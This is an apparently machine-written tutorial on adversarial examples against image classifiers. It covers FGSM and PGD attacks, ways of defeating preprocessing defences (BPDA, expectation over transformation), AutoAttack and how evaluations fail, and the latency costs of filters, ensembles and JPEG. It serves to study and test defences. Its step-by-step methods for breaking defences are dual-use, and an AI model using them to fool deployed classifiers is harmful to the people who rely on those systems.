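# Real-time defence of image classifiers against adversarial examples by preprocessing and model ensembles

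## What is an adversarial example, and where can a defence act?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as a breed of dog, a type of road sign, or a healthy or diseased retina. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to label pictures from large collections of labelled images. They do well on ordinary photographs, but a very slight change, chosen in the right way, can usually make a network mislabel a photograph without a person noticing any difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have worked on defences since 2013, when the problem became known for deep networks. Some defences act at the moment of classification: they blur, compress or rebuild each image before the network receives it, or they run several networks on the same image and take a vote. These steps delay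 the classification of every image, attacked or not, which is a problem when a decision is needed quickly, as in a car approaching a junction.

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. An 8-bit file stores each value as one of 256 levels, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The classifier computes a score for each class from x, and the label, f(x), is the class with the highest score. The usual test is ImageNet-1K, a set of web photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images because the labels of its test set are not public (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

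Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples and first defined them formally in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the classifier f assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. On handwritten digits, an average change of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

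Most later work fixes the size in advance and asks whether any image within reach gets a wrong label. Let y be the correct label of x, and suppose that f(x) = y. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x within the perturbation budget ε if

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and f(x′) ≠ y.

A budget of 8/255 thus lets every value move by up to eight levels in either direction. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. The budget is a conventional stand-in for a change that a person would not notice. Some studies limit the summed squared change instead, and budgets under the two measures are not directly comparable. A limit on the maximum change per pixel must also be read against the range of pixel values. An ε of 8 in older papers usually means 8/255. Where pixel values run from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is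 about an eighth of one level, which is finer than an 8-bit file can store.

### From one gradient step to many

A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it computes the score s = w·x + b for an image x and labels the image "stop sign" when s is positive. Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by w·δ. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, they lower the score most by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative weight. Each value lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that for n pixel values with an average absolute weight of m, the total shift is εmn.

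Put numbers in. Let n be 150,528, let every weight be +0.001 or −0.001, and let the untouched image score +2.0, a comfortable "stop sign". (Assume too that no pixel is so dark or so bright that it cannot move.)

| Change to each pixel value | Shift in score | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | −0.59 | +1.41 | stop sign |
| 3/255 | −1.77 | +0.23 | stop sign |
| 4/255 | −2.36 | −0.36 | something else |
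| 8/255 | −4.72 | −2.72 | something else |

At 8/255, each pixel value shifts the score by only about 0.00003, but the shifts all add up in the same direction. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.012, smaller by a factor of about 388 (the square root of n). The total also depends on image size. With the same weights, a budget of 8/255 shifts the score of a 32 by 32 image by less than 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but it leaves near-black-and-white digits legible.

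A neural network is not linear, so the attacker works with an approximation. The loss L(x, y) is the number that training drives down; it is large when the network gives the correct label y a poor score. Near x, a small change δ alters the loss by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value. This is the same sum as before with g in place of w, except that the attacker now wants it large. The best choice within the budget is to move every pixel by ε in the direction of its slope:

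x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It costs one run of the network forwards and one backwards.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines through the space of images, and found markedly more bends in the direction used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than in a random one. This weakens the explanation given by Goodfellow and colleagues, who took FGSM's success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. FGSM still works, but its single straight step will often miss the most damaging change within the allowed size because the network's response is not linear.

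Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the slope afresh after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)).

Here gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ, α is the step size, and "clip" limits each pixel's change from its original value to the budget ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from random points inside the budget and found that the loss soon levelled off at similar values from each start. They took this as a sign that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone.

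Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show that accuracy falls as an attack takes more steps. They trained a network on adversarial examples to harden it, then attacked it at a budget of 8/255. The same network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Networks that they had trained only on FGSM examples, at large budgets, had no resistance to PGD. Any measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower, and accuracy under FGSM alone overstates a network's robustness.

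### One image on its way to a decision

When a car approaches a stop sign, for example, its camera's sensor records the light, and the camera's electronics turn the recording into an 8-bit colour image, which is often compressed. The onboard computer decodes the image, resizes it to the network's input size and rescales the values. The network computes a score for each class, the class with the highest score becomes the label, and another program decides whether to brake.

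An attacker can interfere with this chain at more than one point. Black and white stickers on road signs have fooled a sign classifier, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST (2025). Such an attack alters the scene itself, so it has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. The budget ε describes an attacker who can write to the file or the data link and set pixel values directly. Attackers outside the laboratory may use neither method. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made the 100 adversarial examples among them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients. Experiments with small budgets therefore measure resistance to only one specific kind of attack.

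A preprocessing defence modifies the rescaled image before it reaches the network. If g is the operation, the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). A filter averages neighbouring pixels or rounds colours to fewer levels. Compression encodes and decodes the image, losing fine detail that may include the perturbation. In purification, a learned generative model reconstructs a clean version of the image, though some authors also use the term for compression. Much of the appeal of these defences is that they need no change to the network. They all add running time to every image, because they are applied without first identifying which images have been tampered with.

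An ensemble defence acts across several networks, giving each the same image and then averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. The networks' running times add up if one processor runs them in turn, but with enough hardware to run them in parallel, the delay is that of the slowest network plus the time to combine the outputs. Some papers also call a blur followed by JPEG compression an "ensemble", though only one network is involved.

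Other defences try to detect an adversarial example rather than classify it correctly. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction. One detector it studies, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. This requires three runs of the classifier instead of one, and when the alarm is raised, the car has no label and something else must decide what to do.

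Adversarial training, the method behind the hardened network above, acts before the system goes into service and adds no time once it is there.

| Defence | Where it acts | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | before the network | one pass over the pixels |
| Compression | before the network | one encoding and one decoding |
| Purification | before the network | one or many runs of a generative model |
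| Ensemble | across networks | one run of each additional network, and a vote |
| Randomised smoothing | repeated runs of one network | one run for each noisy copy of the image |
| Adversarial training | during training | none |

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. It belongs in the table because NIST lists it among the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. The other two are adversarial training and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's outputs. NIST does not list filters, compression or plain voting. Their omission does not prove that they fail, but anyone who proposes them needs to show that they work.

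### What the attacker knows

An attacker facing a defended classifier can compute gradients for the bare network f or for the whole chain f(g(x)). A perturbation made for f alone may no longer fool f after g is applied, while one made for the whole chain already accounts for g. Results therefore depend heavily on what the attacker knows. The literature has three standard terms for this knowledge, but not everyone uses them in the same way.

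NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including any defence. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit images and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, for instance knowing the network's architecture but not its parameters. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which studies compression as a defence, defines the levels only by what the attacker knows about the defence. Its black-box attacker does not know that the defence exists but may use the classifier's gradients. Its grey-box attacker can run the defence but cannot compute gradients through it, and its white-box attacker can do both. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tests filters against an attacker who has full access to the network but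 no knowledge of the filter. It calls this attacker white-box, but the same attacker is black-box by the definitions in *Keep It Real* and fits best as grey-box under NIST's.

He et al. distinguish between static and adaptive adversaries, which is the distinction that matters for a preprocessing defence. A static adversary is unaware of the defence, while an adaptive adversary knows it and designs the attack around it.

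An attacker who cannot see inside the target can still attack it, because an image made to fool one network often fools another, a property called transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, computes gradients on it, and sends the resulting image to the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in 2013, though the effect was modest between their two small digit networks. Examples made for one caused 6.6% errors on the other, and 20.3% in the opposite direction. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network lost less accuracy to examples computed on other networks than to those computed on itself. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself left 50.0% accuracy, while the same attack left 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy and 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training, close to the network's 87.3% on untouched images.

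Ordinary networks are more vulnerable to transferred examples. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that 91.1% to 93.4% of examples transferred between vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks (the older design, built from small sliding filters). *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found much weaker transfer from the convolutional Inception-v3 to a vision transformer than in the reverse direction. The choice of source network therefore matters. A common choice is ResNet-50, the default source in the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). Mukta and colleagues report 100% transfer in both directions between ResNet50 and the smaller MobileNetV2 at every budget. That figure looks too high, since at their smallest budget an attack made directly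 on ResNet50 succeeded only 94.2% of the time.

An ensemble's vote helps only if some members still classify the adversarial image correctly. Where nine in ten adversarial examples transfer between models, most members will misclassify the same image.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the system classifies correctly with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. Mukta and colleagues measured both for JPEG compression, at quality 75, in front of the small network EfficientNetB0. They used 500 images, all of which the undefended network classified correctly. Compression made the network misclassify 79 of the unaltered images, leaving 421 correct, a clean accuracy of 84.2%. FGSM at their smallest budget fooled the undefended network on all 500 images. With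 compression, the network classified 2 of the attacked images correctly, a robust accuracy of 0.4%.

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, usually calculated only over images the network classified correctly before the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under the twenty-step attack. If the attack corrected none of the network's existing mistakes, it succeeded on 41.5 of every 87.3 correctly classified images, or 47.5%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 54.2% because it also counts images the network already misclassified.

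"Defence success rate" can hide a similar shift. Mukta and colleagues report a rate of 52.23% for ResNet50 when a filter reduces the colour depth to 4 bits. This appears to be 246 of the 471 images that had fooled the model, since no whole number of images out of 500 gives that percentage. The model had classified the other 29 correctly despite the attack, but the filter may have made it misclassify some of them, so the robust accuracy could be anywhere from 49.2% to 55.0%.

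## How are a defence's accuracy and runtime measured?

Some preprocessing defences make standard attacks fail without making the classifier harder to fool. For example, a filter might reduce each colour from 256 levels to 16. The remaining levels lie 17 apart on the original scale, so every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102. Moving a pixel from 100 to 99 or 101 therefore changes neither the filtered image nor the loss. The gradient of the loss is zero for that pixel and for every other pixel that is not exactly at the edge of a step, so PGD has no direction to follow. It returns the image it started from, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. However, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still lower the pixel from 100 to 92, which the filter turns into 85. The network then receives a change of 17 levels, about twice the budget.

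Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist near an input but the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to three causes. An operation such as rounding may have no useful gradient. A random operation gives a different gradient on every run. A defence that repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input can produce gradients that shrink towards zero or become extremely large. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, most of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

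Masking often shows in the results. Without it, many small steps should work at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot. The attack's success rate should also rise with the budget and reach 100% once the attacker may change every pixel without limit. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. The white-box attack should have been at least as strong as the transferred examples, and a better one by Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 30%.

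A defence can mask gradients even if nothing in it rounds or randomises. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a ResNet-18 classifier and trained only the denoiser, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, fifty steps of PGD lowered accuracy only from 91% to 88%. When the attacker left the denoiser out of the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to zero. Networks with this front end also kept some accuracy under PGD at a budget of 1, which allows the attacker to replace the whole image.

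### Backward pass differentiable approximation

An attacker computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the defence and the network to obtain the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, combining the slopes of each operation. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, uses the real defence in the forward pass and a smooth substitute for it in the backward pass.

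Most preprocessing returns an image close to the one it received. The simplest substitute is therefore the identity, an operation that changes nothing and has a slope of 1. For a defence g and a network f, the attacker uses

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the image x. The attacker filters the image, computes which way each filtered pixel should move to raise the network's loss, and moves the original pixel that way. Suppose that lowering the pixel in the colour example raises the loss, and that PGD moves one level at a time. The first six steps take the pixel from 100 to 94 and leave its filtered value at 102. The seventh takes it to 93, and the filtered value drops to 85. Because individual steps are inexact, BPDA often needs more of them than an ordinary attack.

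An attacker can also use a substitute other than the identity. Räber and colleagues also trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to imitate each compression method, and for JPEG an attacker can use a smooth version of the codec. But a learned substitute can work less well than no substitute. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested this on BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image operations. The tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

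| Gradient used for BaRT's operations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Learned substitutes for most operations | 52.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, learned substitute elsewhere | 25.2% |

The learned substitutes were small networks in which each output pixel depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions. They could not reproduce a crop, which can move pixels much further across an image 224 pixels wide. A failed attack using a single substitute is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The attacker should use the exact gradient where one exists and is usable.

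### Expectation over transformation

A random defence might shift, resize or add noise to each image differently every time. A gradient from one run shows how to fool the network under that particular draw, and the next draw may undo the attack. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average. At each step the attacker draws k random transformations t₁, …, tₖ and averages the gradients:

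∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

Here E is the average over all transformations the defence might draw. The attacker needs to know the distribution the defence draws from, but not the next draw. If the draws are independent, the random error in the average of k gradients is proportional to 1/√k, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many gradients.

One 2018 defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. A random classifier may label the same image correctly on one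 run and wrongly on the next, so counting a single error as a success would make any random defence look worse than it is.

Attackers do not always need EOT to break a random defence. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues re-examined random defences that others had broken with EOT. When the defence had little randomness, an ordinary attack with more and smaller steps also worked, presumably because the random errors averaged out over the steps. If a defence combines randomness with rounding, the attacker needs both EOT and BPDA.

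### AutoAttack and its blind spots

Researchers who test their own defence choose the attack's step size, number of steps and loss, and a poor choice makes the defence look more accurate than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, which removes most of these choices. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that begin with a step of twice the budget and halve it when progress slows. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that make the classifier's scores worse. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

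The two versions of PGD differ in their loss. The usual loss depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and a defence can cause this simply by multiplying all its scores by a large constant. Croce and Hein's alternative compares differences between scores:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

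Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores among all labels. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the loss does not change.

Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models that always give the same output for the same image. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. On one CIFAR-10 model with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB caused no additional errors, so used alone it would have made the model look almost invulnerable. Square Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, compared with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%.

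Random defences are harder to test. The standard package does not average gradients. When it detects randomness, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests a special version. The special version averages 20 gradients per PGD step but omits the gradient-free Square Attack, so it is weak against defences that both randomise and mask gradients. Boytsov and colleagues built such a defence from three adversarially trained networks, each behind a denoiser, with one network chosen at random for each image. Accuracy at 8/255 was 90.8% under the special version, even after they added Square Attack, but adversarial examples computed without the denoisers reduced it to 18.2%.

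Randomness alone did not cause this failure. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a random choice among three networks of different designs without denoisers. Against this defence, AutoAttack left 29% accuracy, close to the networks' average of 30% under ordinary PGD. But complicated random preprocessing can also defeat AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a series of random operations, all with usable gradients, to be as robust as possible on Imagenette. AutoAttack with EOT left 85.5% accuracy, while an attack they designed for the defence left 6.3%.

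The way an ensemble combines its outputs can also mask gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers using an unusual ranking rule. Under AutoAttack, the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They then replaced the ranking rule with a plain average, computed adversarial examples against this easier version and tested them on the original defence. When they also used EOT, more steps and a different loss, accuracy fell to 11.3%.

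Some evaluations also overstate the accuracy of test-time defences, which run an optimisation procedure for each new image. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial one. This is harmless if the same classifier is attacked and evaluated, but some authors ran AutoAttack on the undefended classifier and tested the defended one on the results, so much of their test set was unaltered. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine test-time defences. One kept 60.9% accuracy on images from AutoAttack but 52.2% when the attack passed on its most damaging attempt for every image.

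*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes randomised models, models whose gradients are generally zero, and models with an optimisation loop at inference. These rules keep unreliable scores off the leaderboard, but they leave many preprocessing defences without a standard score. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. For these defences it is at best that, and someone has to design an adaptive attack by hand.

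Adaptive attacks can also contain mistakes. The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues reported incorrect results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The corrected version saves the finished images and checks them with a separate program. To check whether an attack is too weak, a tester can retrain the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then count how many the attack finds. The attack in the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

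Careful attacks take a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each, which makes as many as 40,000 gradient calculations for one image. If each took 50 ms, a single image would need over half an hour, and 1,000 images would need 23 days. They tested 100 images, which at an accuracy of 11% gives a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to establish a fall from 62%, but too small to rank two defences a few points apart. A slow defence is harder to test thoroughly, but as Athalye and colleagues point out, that does not make it more robust, since an attacker who needs ten seconds per image instead of one still succeeds.

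### Adding up the time for one image

Latency is the time from an image's arrival to its classification. For a defended classifier it has up to three parts:

T = T_pre + T_model + T_agg.

T_pre is the time for preprocessing, T_model is the time for the network, and T_agg is the time to combine outputs, which is zero if there is only one. The overhead factor is T divided by the undefended classifier's runtime on the same hardware.

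For an ensemble of n networks with times T₁ to Tₙ, run in turn on one processor, this becomes

T = T_pre + (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) + T_agg.

With a separate processor for each network, it becomes

T = T_pre + max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + T_sync + T_agg.

T_sync is the time spent distributing the image and collecting the results. For example, three networks might need 4, 6 and 9 ms, with 0.1 ms for the vote, 0.3 ms for synchronisation and no preprocessing. The ensemble then takes 19.1 ms if the networks run in sequence and 9.4 ms if they run in parallel. The overhead factors are 4.8 and 2.4 relative to the 4 ms network alone, but 2.1 and 1.04 relative to the 9 ms network, so an overhead factor means little without a stated baseline.

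Three networks started at once on a single graphics processor (GPU) may take longer than the slowest of them would take alone. If one network already uses most of the GPU's capacity, the networks slow each other down, and the total time approaches the sum of their separate runtimes.

Memory use grows with the number of networks in an ensemble, whether they run in sequence or in parallel. A network with 25 million parameters at four bytes each occupies 100 MB, so five such networks occupy 500 MB. Each network also needs working memory for its intermediate results. Networks that run in sequence can reuse the same working memory, while those that run in parallel each need their own. Loading the networks one at a time from storage would save memory but add the loading time to every image. A defence that runs one network on several altered copies of an image stores the parameters only once.

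### Batches and slow images

Published speeds are often measured on batches of images. A GPU does many calculations at once, and a single small image may leave much of it idle. Suppose a network takes 2 ms for one image and 16 ms for a batch of 32. The batch gives a throughput of 2,000 images per second, or 0.5 ms per image, but no image gets a label until 16 ms have passed. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would also need about a second to fill the batch. For a system that must act on each picture as it arrives, the relevant figure is the 2 ms at batch size one. A defence that adds little time per image in large batches may add much more at batch size one.

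Even a careful throughput benchmark does not measure latency, the time a single image takes to pass through. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) timed eight ways of decoding and preparing photographs for a GPU in batches of 256. The fastest, NVIDIA's DALI library, delivered a median of 19.7 batches per second, or about 5,000 images. This averages 0.2 ms per image only because fifteen threads handle different images at once and the pipeline prepares batches in advance. Each image takes longer than that to pass through. The benchmark measures how often a batch is ready, which is what someone training a network needs to know.

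Its timing method is still a good example to follow. The program ran one batch before starting the clock, because first runs often include one-off work such as loading code and reserving memory. It also waited for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. A program usually queues work on the GPU and carries on, so stopping the clock before the GPU finishes could measure only the time needed to fill the queue.

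Average latency can hide occasional long delays. Suppose that 98 of every 100 images take 5 ms and the other two take 50 ms, perhaps because another program was using the processor. The mean is 5.9 ms, but the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of images finish, is 50 ms. At 30 images per second, a slow one arrives every 1.7 seconds on average. Whether a system meets its deadlines depends more on these slow cases, called the tail, than on the mean. Measuring the tail takes many timings, because only one image in a run of 100 lies beyond the 99th percentile.

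Parallel ensembles have worse tail latency than single networks when the vote needs every network's output, because it must wait for the slowest. If each of five networks is slow on 2% of images, independently of the others, at least one is slow on 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of images. On shared hardware the delays may coincide, which would lower this figure. Some defences also take longer on some images by design, for instance when they repeat an operation until the result stops changing.

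### The same filter on two processors

How much a filter's running time matters depends on how long the network takes to classify the image. For example, a filter might take 1 ms, and the network 400 ms on an ordinary processor (CPU) or 2 ms on an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that is built for this kind of calculation. On the CPU, the filter raises the total from 400 to 401 ms, which nobody would notice. On the accelerator, it raises the total from 2 to 3 ms, so the classifier handles a third fewer images per second if the two steps run one after the other.

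Moving an image can take longer than filtering it. The CPU and the accelerator often have separate memories, and an undefended system might shrink a camera picture to 224 by 224 pixels on the CPU and send only that version. Those 150,528 bytes take about 0.01 ms to send at an assumed 12 GB per second. A defence that filters the picture on the accelerator before shrinking it must send the full picture. A picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has 24.9 million values, which take 2.1 ms to send at one byte each, twice as long as the filter takes to run. If the software first converts them to four-byte numbers, sending them takes 8.3 ms.

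| Set-up (illustrative) | Transfer | Filter | Network | Total | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | none | 1 ms | 400 ms | 401 ms | 1.0025 |
| Accelerator, small image sent | 0.01 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3.0 ms | 1.5 |
| Accelerator, full picture sent, one byte per value | 2.1 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | 5.1 ms | 2.5 |
| Accelerator, full picture sent, four bytes per value | 8.3 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | 11.3 ms | 5.6 |

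The table leaves out the time taken to shrink the picture, a step that both the defended and the undefended system need. It also assumes that the picture is copied to the accelerator only once. If a later operation can run only on the CPU, the system has to copy the picture back to the CPU and then to the accelerator again, and each copy may make one chip wait for the other.

Runtime depends as much on software as on the chip. In Iglovikov's benchmark, a pipeline with a median filter ran 16 times faster with one version of the Pillow image library than with another, with the same calling code. With the TorchVision library, moving to the GPU raised the speed of adding noise from 4.8 to 17.2 batches per second, but lowered the speed of evening out an image's contrast from 11.7 to 6.5. (Iglovikov maintains one of the other libraries in the comparison, which was slower than DALI.) A paper that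 calls a filter "fast" or "slow" may therefore be describing one implementation of it. Preprocessing on the GPU can also compete with the network for computing power and memory, so adding up separately timed parts may understate the total runtime.

### What a fair comparison reports

Two defences are comparable only if their authors used the same images, the same undefended classifier and the same hardware, and reported:

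- the dataset, the number of images, the margin of error, and whether they kept only images that the classifier already labelled correctly
- clean and robust accuracy, with and without the defence
- the perturbation budget, how they measured it, and a separate check that every attacked image stays within it
- what the attacker knows about the network, the defence and its random choices, in words and not only as "white-box" or "black-box"
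- the number of steps and restarts, the loss, any substitute gradients, and the number of gradients averaged at each step
- the results of at least one attack designed for the defence and one that uses no gradients
- for a random defence, the number of runs per image and the rule for counting an attack as successful
- the processor, software versions and number format, and which operations run on which chip
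- latency at batch size one, from the image's arrival to its label, including decoding and transfers, with throughput and its batch size given separately
- separate times for preprocessing, each network and the vote, as well as the measured total
- the median and 99th percentile as well as the mean, with the number of timed images and warm-up runs
- peak memory, and the number of processors that an ensemble needs to reach its stated time

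## What do simple filters and JPEG compression cost, and what do they stop?

The preprocessing defences that need the least computation are standard image-processing operations. Each one discards some image detail to try to remove the perturbation with it. They discard different kinds of detail, so a perturbation that one filter removes can survive another.

Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer levels of each colour. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) multiply a value between 0 and 1 by 2ᵇ − 1, where b is the number of bits, round the result to a whole number and divide it by 2ᵇ − 1. Four bits leave 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale, as in the earlier colour example.

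Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose width σ, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it, and its parameter is the window size. Resizing shrinks the picture, for instance to half its width and height, and enlarges it again.

Total variation denoising searches for a new picture z that stays close to the original x but has smaller differences between adjacent pixels. It minimises

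½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels. A larger λ gives a flatter picture. Finding z usually takes many passes over the image, while the other filters need one or two.

A grey patch with every pixel at 100 shows how these operations differ. An attacker could add a checkerboard of +8 and −8 to it, turn one pixel white, or raise every pixel by 8.

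| Operation | Checkerboard of +8 and −8 | One pixel raised to 255 | Every pixel raised by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | grows slightly, to 102 and 85 | stays at 255 | disappears |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | disappears | drops to 125 and spreads | stays |
| Median, 3 by 3 | stays | disappears | stays |
| Total variation, λ = 10 | disappears | drops to 215 | stays |
| Half size and back, averaging blocks of four | disappears | drops to 139 and spreads | stays |

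Of these defences, only bit-depth reduction removes the uniform rise of 8, and only because the area is plain. In a textured area, the pixel values are spread out between levels that are 17 apart. Adding 8 to each pixel then pushes about 8 in every 17 of them past a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 17, so the average rise is still 8. This average matters because an attack works by adding up many small shifts in the same direction, as the linear classifier showed.

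An attacker who knows the filter can choose a perturbation that it does not remove. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues, run against each filter separately on CIFAR-10, fooled the network on every image. Against a 2 by 2 median filter, the average perturbation was no larger than with no filter (0.205 against 0.214, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes). Reducing the colours to 3 bits raised the average to 0.945, which the researchers still judged imperceptible.

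### JPEG, step by step

JPEG removes detail more selectively. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023), which makes perturbations that survive being uploaded to social networks, divides JPEG encoding into five main steps:

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values per pixel.
2. It usually stores the two colour values at a lower resolution, because people see fine detail mainly in brightness.
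3. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
4. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat average to a fine checkerboard.
5. Quantisation divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

The file stores these whole numbers, compressed without further loss. The decoder multiplies them by the step sizes and reverses the other operations. Nearly all the loss comes from the coarser colour and the rounding. Suppose an attacker raises a coefficient of 12 that has a step size of 40.

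| Coefficient | Divided by 40 | Rounded | After decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (original) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 1 | 40 |

JPEG's rounding erases some changes and magnifies others. A change from 12 to 18 disappears because both values round to the same number. A change from 12 to 22 crosses the rounding threshold at 20, so the network receives a difference of 40 instead of 10.

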